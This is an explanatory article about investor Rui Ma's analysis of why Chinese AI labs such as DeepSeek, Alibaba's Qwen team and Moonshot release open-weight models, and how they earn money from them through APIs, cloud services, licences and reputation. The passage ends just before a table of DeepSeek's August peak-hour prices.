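# Rui Ma on why Chinese AI labs release open-weight models

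## Rui Ma, open weights and how a lab can earn from a model it gives away

Rui Ma is an investor and analyst of Chinese technology who founded the research firm Tech Buzz China. In 2025 and 2026 she has often commented on an unusual business practice among several of China's leading AI developers, including the startups DeepSeek and Moonshot and the Qwen team at the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. They spend heavily on training large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, and then let anyone download them for free. The leading American labs mostly keep their strongest models on their own servers. The Chinese practice continues. In late November, People's Daily Online reported in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) that Moonshot had just released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the world's largest freely downloadable model.

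### Ma's career and outlook

Ma treats the practice as a business question, which fits her career. She has a degree in electrical engineering and computer science from Berkeley. According to ChinaFile's *Rui Ma*, she spent a decade in private equity and mergers and acquisitions at the Raine Group, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch, in Silicon Valley and China. She later became an investment partner at the venture firm 500 Startups, now called 500 Global. She founded Tech Buzz China in 2018 to explain Chinese technology companies to investors and entrepreneurs.

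In October 2026 Ma told Bernard Leong, host of the Analyse Podcast, that she had spent two years at a very small AI startup in Silicon Valley, overseeing sales and some of its operations (*Mapping the China AI Ecosystem with Rui Ma*, 2026). Having tried to sell AI to companies herself gives some weight to her remarks on who will pay for it. She also said that e-commerce and similar consumer businesses still made up at least half of her firm's research in 2023, but that it now looks almost exclusively at AI and robotics, with some new energy and a little on semiconductors.

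Ma lives in the San Francisco Bay Area, as AI Proem notes in *Investment themes from China's internet era to AI era*, and told Leong that she spends two to four weeks of every quarter in China. She does research on these visits, and on some of them Tech Buzz China also takes paying groups to meet Chinese companies. In April 2026 it ran two trips for roughly 30 investors, founders and operators from more than ten countries, Ma wrote in *China's Humanoid Robots Aren't Ready* (2026), a newsletter post signed "Rui". The firm then stopped open enrolment for the rest of the year and offered custom trips for groups. Ma also runs an investment syndicate, which lets individuals back startups together. It invests in companies whose Chinese founders want to expand abroad and expects about one deal a year, according to AngelList's *Invest with Tech Buzz China*.

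Ma's syndicate looks for early-stage companies, so she seems unlikely to have a direct stake in Alibaba or DeepSeek. Her trips give her a less direct incentive to be positive, since they sell better when Chinese technology looks exciting and depend on companies being willing to host them again. Still, she does publish unflattering conclusions. After the April trips, she wrote that humanoid robots were nowhere near ready to be household helpers and that the sector had plenty of waste and hype, even though her guests had spent about half their time on that industry.

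Ma told Leong that she is a techno-optimist and that a quiz had recently labelled her a "defensive accelerationist". She said this apparently meant that she supported acceleration, but not because she expected AI to take over and destroy the world. She sees much more promise in AI as "a tool to defend ourselves against bad actors" and as a way of solving other problems. She reported the label with some amusement, so it shouldn't be read as a worked-out doctrine. She also said that China is trying to make intelligence "too cheap to meter". Someone who hopes for cheap, widely used AI will probably approve of companies that give models away.

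### What a lab publishes when it publishes weights

A language model is essentially a large collection of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts these billions or trillions of weights until the model can predict text well, according to the Scientific American article *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The weights hold most of what the model has learned, and nobody can run the model without them.

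Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it costs money every time. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026, has 2.4 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a common compact format, the file is about 2.4 terabytes, and normally all of it has to be in the memory of specialised chips while the model runs. The free download is therefore of little direct use to someone with a laptop, though developers often also publish smaller models that run on modest machines.

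With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Customers use the model through an app or an API, a paid interface that lets software send requests to a model someone else hosts. API sellers measure usage in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of one. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model privately and modify it.

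Many researchers reserve the stricter term "open source" for models whose developers also share the training data and training code. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), describes this as uncommon. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay told Scientific American, "'Open weight' is not the same as 'open source.'" In China, people use the two terms interchangeably. People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, says that "open source" in AI primarily means open weights. Chinese companies' announcements are best read with that meaning.

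The difference matters commercially because outsiders who hold only the weights can use and adapt the model but cannot repeat the training that produced it, so the lab keeps its data and much of its know-how. But the developers of all four model families that Meinhardt and colleagues profiled (Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5) also published technical reports on their methods, which disclose some of that know-how.

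The licence determines what people may do with the download. DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 were released under the MIT License, one of the shortest and most permissive software licences. It lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the work, as long as they keep the copyright notice. Qwen3 was released under Apache 2.0, which allows much the same and adds a patent grant, the developer's promise not to sue users over patented techniques inside the model. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT License that requires services with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to credit the model. None of these licences requires payment, so a company can build a large business on any of these models without paying the developer.

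In December 2024, DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. DeepSeek dropped those limits for R1 a month later.

### How the money comes back

Alibaba's release of Qwen3.8-Max shows how a lab can start earning from a model before it releases the weights. On 3 August 2026, as Zhang reported in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026), Alibaba opened a paid API for the model and said that the weights would follow the next week. Until the weights appeared, anyone who wanted to use the model had to buy access from Alibaba. Customers outside China paid $2 per million tokens sent to the model and $6 per million tokens it produced. If a programmer's tool sends 50,000 tokens of code and gets 5,000 back, the request costs 10 cents plus 3 cents. Alibaba pays for chips and electricity out of that 13 cents, and whatever is left goes towards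 the cost of training.

A lab can keep earning from its API after it releases the weights. Most customers don't want to assemble the hardware for a model with trillions of weights, and the developer is an obvious place to buy access. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American, "They still make money in a number of ways." He pointed out that Moonshot can keep selling API access and subscriptions while other companies host the same model.

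A company with a cloud business can also use a free model to attract paying cloud customers. A customer who picks a free Qwen model still needs computing power to run it, along with storage and other software. Alibaba, China's leading cloud provider, rents out all of this, and names HP and AstraZeneca as clients in its marketing. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model, and Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that such government adoption abroad could bring Alibaba more cloud customers, in this case from across Southeast Asia.

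DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud of their own, so contracts with individual organisations matter more to them. A ministry or bank may refuse to send its documents to anyone else's servers. It can run an open-weight model on its own machines instead, and may pay the developer to install the model, adapt it to local data and maintain it. DeepSeek has reportedly done such work for Chinese public bodies. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a March 2025 report that at least 72 local government agencies had built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems. That figure is a poor guide to DeepSeek's income, because the licence let the agencies use the model for free and Chinese state media described local data offices and technical partners doing much of the work.

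Reputation can make it cheaper for a lab to hire researchers and raise capital, though it brings in no revenue directly. Meinhardt and colleagues note that researchers at these labs see open release as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community. Kevin Xu, another analyst of Chinese technology, argues in *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* that an open lab with corporate backing can pay industry salaries while letting academics continue to discuss their work publicly, which helps it attract and keep them.

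In the post signed "Rui", Ma wrote that many Chinese AI companies go on releasing very large models because this is "a core part of the marketing and fundraising game". Her sentence is about the size of the models and does not mention open weights. Applying it to open weights is an easy inference, since so many of these companies publish their models. Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026) summarised reports from October that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion, with the internet company Tencent among the backers. Investors evidently did not mind that DeepSeek gives its models away, but it is harder to say whether they paid more because of it, since a closed lab with equally good models might have raised as much.

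Investors may also lose patience sooner in China than in America. In the same post, Ma argued that much Chinese capital comes from state or quasi-state funds, whose managers must be careful not to lose public money, and that companies with such backers face pressure to turn a profit quickly. She was writing about Chinese technology companies in general. If she is right, a lab can rely on its reputation for a while but needs paying customers fairly soon. Meinhardt and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that it was still unclear how lucrative any of these strategies would be.

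### What a lab gives up

Once the weights are public, another company can download them, run them on its own chips and sell API access to the same model. Because that company did not pay for training, it can profit while charging only a little more than the cost of inference, and its costs may be lower than the developer's if it has better chips or more efficient software. The developer then has to cut its own price or lose customers. When a customer leaves, the developer also loses that customer's usage data, which would have helped it improve its next model. The developer cannot withdraw the weights once thousands of people have copied them.

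Labs without a popular app or a cloud feel this most. In the unsigned post *Forget the Leaderboard* (2026), Tech Buzz China observed that these labs have to build an audience from scratch, win business customers one at a time, or sell tokens through "someone else's cloud at someone else's margin".

How much a lab loses depends on how many of those customers it could have served. American export controls have limited Chinese labs' access to advanced chips since 2022, and Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot loses no revenue when a customer it has to turn away goes to another host, and that customer still helps make the model better known. "By open-weighting it, you basically unlock all that extra compute capacity," Chan told Scientific American, meaning the chips that outside companies have already bought. A company with a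 big cloud of its own is more likely to lose a sale when a customer uses a rival host.

The comparison with a closed model can also overstate what the closed model would earn, because a lab has trouble charging much for its model if a competitor gives away one that is nearly as good. Meinhardt and colleagues describe this kind of pressure. The chief executive of Baidu, the Chinese search company, was among the country's loudest advocates of closed models, but Baidu released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

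### Where Ma has set out her views

Ma does not seem to have put her whole explanation in one place. Parts of it are in interviews, such as the one with Leong and *Inside China's AI Boom*, an episode of the podcast Into Asia. Other parts are in her posts on X, in Tech Buzz China's newsletter, and in the China AI Atlas, the firm's free online database of Chinese labs. Reletter's directory entry *Rui's Substack* lists her personal newsletter as free and monthly, but the newsletter's recent issues are about manufacturing, electricity and her trips.

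Ma's interviews and her reports from China have different weaknesses. In interviews she answers the host's questions off the cuff, and Leong published an edited transcript, so some of the wording may not be hers. Ma wrote that much of what companies told her groups in April 2026 was "explicitly confidential", and she gave her impressions instead of quotations, so readers have to trust her interpretation of what she heard.

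An unsigned post in the firm's newsletter is evidence of the firm's view and only indirectly of Ma's, though she presumably agrees with most of what her firm publishes. Reletter's entry *Tech Buzz China Insider* lists three author accounts: Tech Buzz China, Rui Ma and Weijin Research. Some posts carry Ma's signature, while others, like *Forget the Leaderboard*, carry only the firm's name and use "we". Ma founded the firm, but she may not have written the unsigned posts. When the firm relaunched its paid edition some years ago, *Tech Buzz China is back!* announced that Ed Sander and Freya Zhang would be the main writers, with Ma choosing topics and editing as a consultant.

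A subscription cost $25 a month at that relaunch, and the firm still keeps its deeper analysis for subscribers. *Forget the Leaderboard*, for example, proposes judging Chinese labs on distribution, commercialisation, compute, talent and their ties to a parent company. The free part covers distribution, but the discussion of how the labs make money is behind the paywall.

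## 2025: DeepSeek's research aims and a home market that pays little

### What R1 changed

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that wrote out its working at length before answering. On several tests it did about as well as o1, OpenAI's closed reasoning model. Few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek, which had grown out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that trades by algorithm.

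China's internet companies were soon using R1 in their own products. Baidu launched a search feature that supported it and Alibaba added it to its office app DingTalk, according to Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Reignites the Internet Gateway Battle* (2025), even though both companies had spent years building their own models. By late March, Chinese technology companies had released a large number of new models, according to The Straits Times' *China floods world with AI models after DeepSeek's success* (2025).

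Many Chinese labs had kept their best models closed until then. Baidu released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June, and Moonshot, whose Kimi chatbot had run on closed models, did the same with K2 in July. Alibaba had been releasing Qwen weights since 2023, but R1 showed that an open release could make an obscure lab famous around the world. It also left other labs trying to sell models no better than a free one.

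### Selling AI or researching ASI

In March 2025 Ma said that a company is "either selling AI or researching ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. In her view, DeepSeek was different because it had chosen the research. She didn't mention open weights in this remark, but it fairly clearly implies that a lab that isn't trying to sell its model loses little when other companies sell it.

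Ma pointed to DeepSeek's hiring as evidence, and other accounts of that hiring support her. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2023 that people who had graduated within the past year or two filled most of its core technical posts. Many had published in leading journals but had no industry experience, according to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. Liang thought students were better suited to research that costs a lot and earns little. Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* describes a flat organisation where people largely did the work they wanted to do. A company preparing a big sales effort would be unlikely to staff itself this way. But recent graduates cost less than veterans, so the hiring alone doesn't prove that DeepSeek put research ahead of sales.

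How Liang spends his own time is perhaps better evidence of DeepSeek's aims. A month after R1 made DeepSeek famous, his only recent public output was a technical paper on making models process long texts more efficiently, according to The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025). He was one of its 15 authors, at least 12 of whom had also worked on R1.

### Liang's own reasons for openness

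Ma's reading agrees with how DeepSeek had described itself from the start, as a research project. When High-Flyer named the new company in May 2023, it said the focus would be human-level AI. Yu (2023) reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that the company aimed both to replicate ChatGPT and to investigate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do most of what people can.

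In a July 2024 interview with Yu, Liang described openness as more a matter of culture than of commerce. He argued that keeping a model closed gives a company only a temporary lead, since even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's lasting advantage as its team and the know-how that the team had built up. He said the company lost little by publishing papers and weights, and that researchers found it rewarding when others built on their work.

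These reasons fill a gap in Ma's account. Her distinction explains why DeepSeek was able to publish its weights, but not why it chose to, since a lab can devote itself to research and publish nothing. Liang's stated motive was that openness attracts and keeps good researchers. He also had a national ambition. Tech Buzz China's *LIANG Wenfeng (梁文锋)* (2026), a profile in the firm's Atlas, quotes him as saying that same year, "China's AI can't stay in the follower's position forever." Founders tend to describe their own motives generously, but Liang was paying for DeepSeek out of his hedge fund's profits, so he had less need than most founders to please investors or customers.

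### What the fundraising did to the research story

Liang turned investors away early in 2025. He was reportedly reluctant to take money that might change DeepSeek's practice of offering free, open models, according to GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment*. He changed his mind in 2026, which is a good test of Ma's reading. DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in June. Its October round raised about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), nearly double the original target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

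The reported reasons for raising the money fit a research lab fairly well. Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) reports that bigger companies were hiring away DeepSeek's researchers. Ten of the nearly 300 people credited on DeepSeek's V4 report had left by the time it came out in April 2026, and a core R1 researcher had reportedly joined ByteDance. Staff held share options, but without outside investors the options had no market price and couldn't compete with large cash offers. The June round set a price and came with a new pool of options worth about 17.5 billion yuan on paper. DeepSeek also wanted to build its own data centres, which would have been hard for High-Flyer to fund alone.

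Liang also kept control. Huxiu reports that he put in about 20 billion of the first 51 billion yuan himself and still holds more than 75% of the company, and that the other first-round investors may have to wait until 2031 to cash out. He told investors in May that open-source AGI research would come before commercialisation, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026). Minutes of a four-hour investor meeting, which leaked in late July, also suggest that research came first. Based on these minutes, ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that DeepSeek had considered shutting down its consumer products in 2025 because it put so little effort into them. Researchers were free to spend about half their time on projects of their own choosing.

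But DeepSeek is now selling AI as well. According to Huxiu, it had revenue of 475 million yuan and a net loss of 715 million from January to July 2026. In September Liang told investors that annualised revenue, the current rate of sales projected over a full year, had reached $1 billion, according to Yang (2026) in *DeepSeek 完成千亿元人民币新一轮融资，消息称联想系投资者入局*. The January to July revenue works out at roughly $120 million a year, so either sales grew about eightfold in a few months or the two figures measure different things. DeepSeek appointed a finance chief in September and hopes to list its shares in Shanghai in early 2027.

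So Ma's distinction described DeepSeek's priorities well in 2025, but it is too simple for the company of late 2026. Liang doesn't accept that DeepSeek must choose between its mission and revenue. He told investors that a worthy mission strengthens a company's path to revenue. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that DeepSeek intends to keep releasing its weights. That plan will face a harder test once DeepSeek has public shareholders, who may be less patient than the backers Liang picked himself.

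### A market that pays little

Most Chinese labs never had a hedge fund to finance them, so the research explanation accounts for much less of their decision to release open-weight models. Ma's other theme from 2025, that Chinese customers don't pay much for language models, applies to the whole industry.

She could draw on a recent trip. In late July 2025 she took a group of AI founders and investors to the World AI Conference (WAIC), a large annual trade fair in Shanghai. The group also met venture capital firms and companies ranging from Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to startups less than a year old, according to Jiang (2025) in *What Silicon Valley Learned in Shanghai*. Ma's interview with AI Proem includes about 14 minutes on the conference under the heading "Willingness to pay for LLMs [large language models] isn't there". The heading is the programme's summary and may not be Ma's wording.

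Her own words are clearer in the October 2026 interview with Leong. She said China's pursuit of intelligence "too cheap to meter" was partly "market reality", because China is "a very price-sensitive market". She gave two reasons: incomes per head are much lower than in many developed countries, and manufacturing makes up a far larger share of the economy and the workforce. She didn't explain why the second reason matters. It may be because chatbots and coding assistants mostly save time for people who work at desks, who make up a smaller share of the workforce in China than in America.

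Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended WAIC in 2026, similarly reported that text models and general assistants earn little meaningful revenue inside China (Graylin and colleagues). Chinese consumers and businesses do pay for AI video, however, so low incomes can't be the only reason text models earn little. Text models have many free or nearly free substitutes, and competition probably matters at least as much as customers' budgets.

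AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine*, by the analyst Grace Shao, nevertheless describes "explosive" growth in recurring revenue at two Chinese labs, Z.ai and MiniMax. This growth is compatible with weak demand at home, because Graylin found that a rising share of Chinese labs' revenue comes from abroad. But saying that Chinese labs can't get anyone to pay would be a poor summary of Ma's point in 2026.

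### From low prices to free weights

The competition began well before R1. In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, an open-weight model. Yu reported that it cost 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million tokens to run, roughly a seventh of the cost of Meta's Llama 3. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba then cut their prices. "We didn't set out to be a catfish; we just accidentally became one," Liang said afterwards. In Chinese business slang, a catfish is a newcomer that forces complacent incumbents to act.

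A price war gives a lab a reason to publish its weights because keeping them secret then protects less profit. Suppose a lab spends 90 cents to process a million tokens. If it can charge $5, it loses $4.10 of profit on every million tokens that a customer buys from a rival host of the same model. If competitors have pushed the price down to $1, it loses only 10 cents, and the extra users and publicity from a free download may well be worth that loss.

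Ma says that Chinese customers are very sensitive to price, which is the first step in this argument. Leong writes in his introduction to their interview that she traces cheap AI to "brutal domestic competition rather than an export plan", though the phrase is his. Ma (2026) writes in *WAIC 2026*, a newsletter post on that year's conference under her name and her firm's, that open-weight models and aggressive pricing "encourage rapid domestic adoption". She treats openness and low prices as two ways of winning users. She doesn't seem to have said that low prices mean openness costs the lab little, so that step is an inference, though it fits what she does say.

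A participant in AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* comes close to making this argument, saying that competition "grinds margins toward zero" when products are nearly identical and customers can switch for free.

The argument doesn't explain why ByteDance and Baidu kept their main models closed in 2024, when they also charged very little and faced the same customers and price war as DeepSeek. Low prices may have meant that any Chinese lab would lose little revenue by releasing its weights, but something else must have determined which labs did so and when. For Baidu, the obvious candidate is the success of R1.

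DeepSeek's margins may not have been close to zero either. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek published an analysis in February 2025 that put R1's theoretical daily revenue at $562,027, with a profit of 545% over costs. DeepSeek calculated these figures as if every user paid R1's full price, although its app was free, and left out the cost of research and training. The figures still suggest that an efficient lab could charge low prices and make good money on each paying customer. If so, DeepSeek was giving up more than the 10-cent example implies.

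### The chip-shortage explanation

Other observers say Chinese labs release open weights because American export controls have left them short of chips. Kyle Chan pointed out that an open release lets a lab draw on outside companies' chips. The shortage is real. DeepSeek plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but Huawei can supply only about 16,000 at first, according to Huxiu. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the international leaders.

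People often confuse this with a different claim, that the shortage made Chinese models efficient. Stanford FSI says Liang concentrated on new model designs because advanced chips were hard to get in China. Shao told Leong in July 2025, in *The Truth About China's Generative AI Revolution Nobody Talks About*, that DeepSeek's engineering had challenged the idea that better AI needs more chips and more money. Neither point explains why DeepSeek published its weights, since a lab can design an efficient model and keep it closed.

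The shortage explains openness much better at some labs than at others. DeepSeek was already publishing weights in 2024, when it had few users to turn away. In his interview that year, Liang called the chip embargo DeepSeek's main problem and gave his reasons for openness, but he didn't connect the two. Alibaba has released the weights of Qwen models for years, though it has far more computing power than the startups. It has lately kept some models closed, which leaders of Chinese labs described to Graylin as a business decision.

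Ma doesn't seem to endorse the chip-shortage explanation. In her post on the 2026 conference, she discusses open weights as a way to maximise adoption, and takes up chips under a separate question, how China can depend less on foreign technology. Tech Buzz China's unsigned post from May 2026 says that every Chinese lab shares a computing constraint, but doesn't give this as a reason for releasing weights. Both explanations can be true, since each describes something that reduces what a lab gives up by releasing its weights. The shortage probably explains more about Moonshot, which had to turn subscribers away in July 2026, than about DeepSeek in 2025.

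## January to June 2026: how each lab reaches users and makes money

In the first half of 2026, Tech Buzz China began comparing the labs as businesses in unsigned posts. The comparison helps explain why some labs publish their best models and others don't. The posts give the firm's view, and only presumably Ma's.

### The China AI Atlas

On 29 May Tech Buzz China introduced the *China AI Atlas*, an online database that covers ten labs working on frontier models (those near the best in the world) and two, 01.AI and Baichuan, that had given up on them. Readers can look up where a lab's researchers studied, who invested in the lab and what its models cost. The Atlas's "About" page calls it an "alpha research product" and warns that public CVs, media reports and company disclosures are uneven. The prices come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models hosted by many companies,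 and can differ from what a lab charges in China.

Tech Buzz China organised the Atlas around five questions instead of a ranking: how a lab reaches users, how it makes money, how much computing power it has, where its talent comes from, and what it gets from a parent company. The firm argues that a model's score on a standard test, or benchmark, is only one input to a business.

Chinese labs may publish weights partly to attract researchers. About 63% of the researchers in the Atlas have a link to a Chinese university, and former DeepSeek staff now lead work at ByteDance and Xiaomi. The labs are recruiting from the same largely domestic pool, so their reputation among researchers matters. Tiezhen Wang used to work with Asian labs for Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models. In AI Proem's *China's open-source ecosytem and the future of AI bootstrapping*, Wang told Grace Shao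 that companies struggled to hire the best people unless they released models, because researchers want public credit for their work. Wang said some companies keep their best model closed and release another to keep researchers happy.

### Labs with an audience and labs without one

According to Tech Buzz China, the ten labs divide most clearly by how they reach users. Five (Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Seed, Tencent's Hunyuan, Xiaomi's MiMo and Meituan's LongCat) are platform-embedded, meaning they belong to companies with apps or devices that huge numbers of people already use. The other five (DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai), MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun) stand alone, so they have to find their own customers or sell through another company's cloud.

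ByteDance benefits from owning the apps where people make and publish videos. Its video model, Seedance 2.0, has over 80% of China's AI-video market by daily computing use, according to the firm, against about 14% for Kuaishou's Kling and 4% for Alibaba's Wanxiang. People use Seedance inside CapCut, a video editor many already have on their phones, and publish the result on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where ByteDance learns from how viewers respond. But its advantage is much smaller outside its own apps. When ByteDance's Doubao assistant tried to carry out tasks in WeChat, Taobao and Alipay, all three restricted it.

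A stand-alone lab can advertise to attract users, but this is expensive. Wang says Moonshot spent tens of millions of yuan a year advertising Kimi, and most of the people it attracted soon left. Wang thinks executives have since learned that having the top score among open models is better advertising, and that the money is better spent on training.

Open weights are particularly good for reaching developers. A programmer can download the model, test it on private data and adapt it without signing a contract. Once a product works well with one model, switching to another takes effort, so the programmer may stay with the same model family and eventually pay for its API. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst (not Rui Ma), told Zhang that closed models are products while open ones create ecosystems, which give a company a more lasting advantage than API sales.

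Alibaba has the strongest results from this approach. It counts more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models and over 300,000 derivative models, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026). These numbers show that developers know Qwen, but they are a poor measure of income, since one user can download a model many times and most derivatives may never bring Alibaba a customer.

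Z.ai has better evidence that developers will pay. It had 242,000 paying subscribers to its coding plan at the end of 2025. *The Month China Closed the AI Stack* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) reported that Z.ai's API business had annualised revenue of about $250 million by the end of March 2026. API calls rose 400% in the first quarter even though Z.ai had raised API prices by about 83%. Z.ai also sells closed models, so these sales can't be attributed to open weights alone.

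The same July post reported that Moonshot would leave enterprise deployment to partners, who would install the model at a company and fit it to the company's systems. Moonshot is betting that a good, efficient model matters more than a large delivery team. Open weights suit this plan because partners can install the model on a customer's own machines, but the partners also collect the fees for that work.

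Tech Buzz China doesn't mention open weights when it discusses distribution, so linking the two is an inference, though it fits the labs' behaviour fairly well. All five stand-alone labs have released weights. ByteDance and Tencent, which have perhaps the strongest consumer apps among the platform companies, were keeping their flagship models closed in spring 2026.

### When a smaller share of more use pays

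A lab that publishes its weights hopes to gain more from extra use than it loses to other hosts. In a hypothetical example, with numbers that don't come from Ma or her firm, a closed model serves 100 units of use, all through the developer's own API. If opening the model raises total use to 500 units and the developer hosts 30% of them, it serves 150 units, 50 more than before.

| Share of the 500 units the developer hosts | Units it keeps | Compared with staying closed |
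| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 250 | 150 more |
| 30% | 150 | 50 more |
| 20% | 100 | the same |
| 10% | 50 | 50 fewer |

Releasing a model's weights earns the developer less than keeping them closed if it hosts less than 20% of the open model's use. This threshold is the closed model's use divided by the open model's, so it would be 50% if opening only doubled use. It is probably low for an obscure lab, because hardly anyone would use its model if it were closed. It is high for a company whose app already reaches most potential users.

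The table applies only if the developer earns the same profit per unit either way. If competition from other hosts halves that profit, 150 units earn only as much as 75 did before, and the threshold rises to 40%.

Labs seldom publish how much of their models' use they host themselves, but there are signs that the share can be small. MERICS, a German research institute, writes in its comment *China's AI competition strategy* that the platforms hosting Chinese models abroad often take the profits. Wang makes the same complaint about hosting companies and chipmakers.

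A licence fee changes the result a great deal. Forkast's *Alibaba pioneers revenue share on open weight models* reports that Moonshot's later licence for Kimi K3 lets it claim up to 30% of large hosts' revenue. If every other host in the example paid the full 30%, a developer hosting only 10% would keep the revenue from its own 50 units and collect fees equal to the revenue from another 135. In practice it would collect less, since small hosts owe nothing and large ones can negotiate or choose another model. Even so, a lab worried about rival hosts could charge them a fee instead of closing its model.

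### Platform companies that release weights anyway

Alibaba, Xiaomi and Meituan all own large platforms and still publish weights, so a lack of distribution can't be the only reason labs do it. These three may do it partly because they have plenty of consumers but need developers. Xiaomi had more than a billion connected devices on its network in 2025, but that gave programmers no reason to try its AI model.

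Xiaomi spent heavily to attract users. *China's Overlooked AI Model Makers* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) reports that by mid-May 2026 it had given away nearly 80 trillion MiMo tokens, towards a target of 100 trillion in 30 days. During the giveaway, MiMo had the highest call volume on OpenRouter. On 27 May Xiaomi cut MiMo's API prices by up to 99%, which brought the price of its best model down to exactly what DeepSeek was charging for its own in China. The giveaway and price cuts make it hard to tell how much the open weights contributed to MiMo's use.

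Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, said the company built MiMo because it needed its own model to control how its devices work. That doesn't explain why Xiaomi publishes MiMo, but publishing seems to cost it little, because it earns its money from phones, cars and appliances. Tech Buzz China writes that MiMo "has to make Xiaomi's devices more valuable". Xiaomi hasn't disclosed MiMo's revenue or how many API customers stay, so outsiders can't check whether this strategy is working.

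Meituan had about 70% of China's food-delivery market in mid-2025 and uses its LongCat model in an ordering assistant and restaurant tools. A competitor that downloads LongCat doesn't get Meituan's records of what shops have in stock, how riders travel or when demand peaks. The firm suggests that LongCat may pay off mainly by improving search and merchant tools, with little visible revenue from the model itself.

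Meituan's experience also shows that a lab can win developers without publishing weights. For months, an anonymous model called Owl Alpha was among the most used on OpenRouter, although developers could reach it only through an API. In late June, the model turned out to be Meituan's.

StepFun, a stand-alone lab, is trying to reach users through phone and car makers by putting its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) into their products, so the division between the two groups is not clear-cut.

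Alibaba's reason for releasing open models is easier to see, since it rents out the computing power they run on. It also trails ByteDance, whose cloud, Volcano Engine, handled 49.5% of the tokens that Chinese businesses bought from hosted models, against 28% for Alibaba Cloud, according to 36Kr figures cited in Tech Buzz China's *Research log*. That gives Alibaba good reason to try competing through openness, although ByteDance leads the market with mostly closed models.

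### DeepSeek V4 and Chinese chips

On 24 April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its first major new open-weight model since R1. Within hours, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell about 9%, even though Hong Kong's main index rose that day. Investors seemed to think the release had hurt DeepSeek's rivals.

Tech Buzz China disagreed, citing J.P. Morgan, which called the fall an overreaction and said V4 was good for the whole sector. V4 showed that Huawei's Ascend chips could run a model of this size, which could ease a shortage that every Chinese lab faces. The firm also noted that V4 came only fourteenth on Code Arena, a ranking of models on coding tasks, behind models from Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba.

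That rank makes V4 look weaker than it was. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) used a broader set of tests and placed V4-Pro, the larger of V4's two versions, second among open-weight models, behind Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Investors also had reason to worry about price. Shao wrote in AI Proem's *DeepSeek's V4 makes Chinese AI labs look like one mega-lab* that V4 would put pressure on Z.ai, MiniMax and Kimi as they tried to charge premium prices. J.P. Morgan and the investors who sold could both have been right, because better Chinese chips would help all the labs over several years, while a cheap rival could hurt the other labs' sales immediately.

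The claim about chips holds for running V4 but may not hold for training it. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips to train the model. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that DeepSeek hadn't disclosed which chips it used for training. The second account is more likely to be right, because in May a DeepSeek product manager told investors that Chinese chips were used for training only in "selected small experimental settings", according to Tech Buzz China's July post. Meituan is the better example for training, because it said in June that it had trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0 entirely on Chinese hardware.

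DeepSeek soon offered V4-Pro at a 75% discount and announced on 22 May that it would be permanent. Tech Buzz China thought the point was "less deflation than using price to validate Chinese chips and storage at scale". In other words, if DeepSeek could serve many customers cheaply on Huawei's chips, others would have more reason to buy those chips.

The firm gave the new price as $0.35 per million input tokens. *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*, by the Yicai reporter Zhang, gives DeepSeek's list price as 3 yuan, or about 44 cents. The lower figure may be an average that includes cached tokens, which cost much less because the system has recently processed the text and can reuse it. The firm also dated the cut to 1 June, but customers were already paying the discounted price by then.

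The "permanent" price lasted less than three months. In August, DeepSeek introduced higher rates for busy hours. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) listed these rates in yuan. The last column below gives the cost of a coding request with 50,000 new input tokens and 5,000 output tokens.

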